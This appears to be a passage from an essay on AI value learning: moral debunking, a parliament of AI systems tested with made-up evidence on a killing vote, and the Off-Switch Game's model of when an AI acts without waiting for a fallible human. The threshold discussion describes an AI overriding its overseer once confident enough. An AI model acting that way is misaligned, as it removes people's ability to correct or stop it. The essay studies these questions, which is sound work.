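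An AI that aims at mind-independent moral facts is especially vulnerable to debunking arguments, because a successful one would undermine its evidence about what those facts are. A constructed target has some protection from them. Ana's love for her brother doesn't depend on any moral fact beyond her, so its evolutionary origin is no reason for the AI to serve it less. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette, which nobody tries to debunk in this way because people's attitudes determine what is polite. A hidden reward would have the same protection if it were purely a fact about Ana's psychology.

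Dale and Saad warn that this protection is incomplete. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up that belief if they learned how it evolved. A procedure that applies the person's own standards under full information would drop the belief too. The claim that morality depends on people's attitudes may also be open to debunking. An AI that came to doubt this claim could still serve Ana if its goal were her synthesis rather than whatever it thought was right. But because that goal wouldn't depend on the AI's moral beliefs, the AI couldn't improve it in response to a good moral argument.

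Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. In one test they suggest, the three members would be a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would give them made-up evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. A single vote against would block the killing. The design could stop one persuasive argument from causing a disaster, but it works only if doing nothing is fairly safe, which Dale and Saad acknowledge isn't the case in highway driving.

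### Who may make the choices?

If designers are open about the rules of a synthesis, as Armstrong wants, Ana can object that a rule puts her health above her pleasure too often, and a regulator can forbid it. But openness also makes it obvious that somebody chose the rule, and Ana may ask what right a company has to choose it. A company that claims to have measured her true values is less likely to face that question.

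It would have made similar choices, though. *The Off-Switch Game* includes a model of a fallible human in which the probability that she allows an action worth U is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a higher β means more mistakes. For actions worth +10 or −10, Ana judges correctly 88% of the time if β is 5 and 73% of the time if β is 10. By the earlier calculation, the AI will act without waiting for her once its confidence passes 88% in the first case and 73% in the second. The number β looks like an ordinary fact about Ana's psychology. But her behaviour alone can't show how much of what she does is error, so whoever sets β partly decides how sure an AI must be before it may ignore her. Spizzirri calls the assumption that people have a utility function "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice", and the description fits β equally well.

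More such choices arise when an AI serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that people may then try to mislead the AI about what they want, as voters sometimes vote tactically. It studies a game in which people show their preferences through choices that affect their own rewards, so pretending to have different preferences reduces those rewards.

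People's happiness can be hard to compare even when they report it honestly. *value learning in the absence of ground truth* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both want the last cookie. Bob says it would give him 3.5 units of happiness and Alice says 1, but her units may be larger than his. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, whose work the post describes, think there is no fact about who would gain more, and that people settle on a convention that could have been different. An AI could learn to predict such conventions. But a convention may depend heavily on who had power when people adopted it, as in the slave-owning town, and an AI that followed it would preserve the unfairness.

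In a comment on the post, Steiner suggested that designers concentrate on rules for judging which rules are good, because nobody has time to write down a complete ethics. This would let an AI revise a bad rule about cookies, but it would also give more influence to whoever wrote the rules for judging rules.

How much authority designers need depends on what the AI can do. Dale and Saad think it may be fine for an assistant that affects only Ana to follow her preferences, but not for a system that could shape humanity's whole future to follow any one person's. For the more powerful system, they mention procedures such as a referendum or a vote by elected delegates. These would give people a say without anyone having to claim to know their true values. But somebody has to decide who may vote, and a referendum in the slave-owning town would have excluded the people with the most at stake.

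A realist can say that excluding them was wrong whatever the townspeople thought, and many people who doubt moral realism would like to be able to say the same. But this doesn't settle who should have the power to act on moral facts. If two groups, or a group and an AI, each claimed to have discovered those facts, people would still need a way to decide which to trust with that power.
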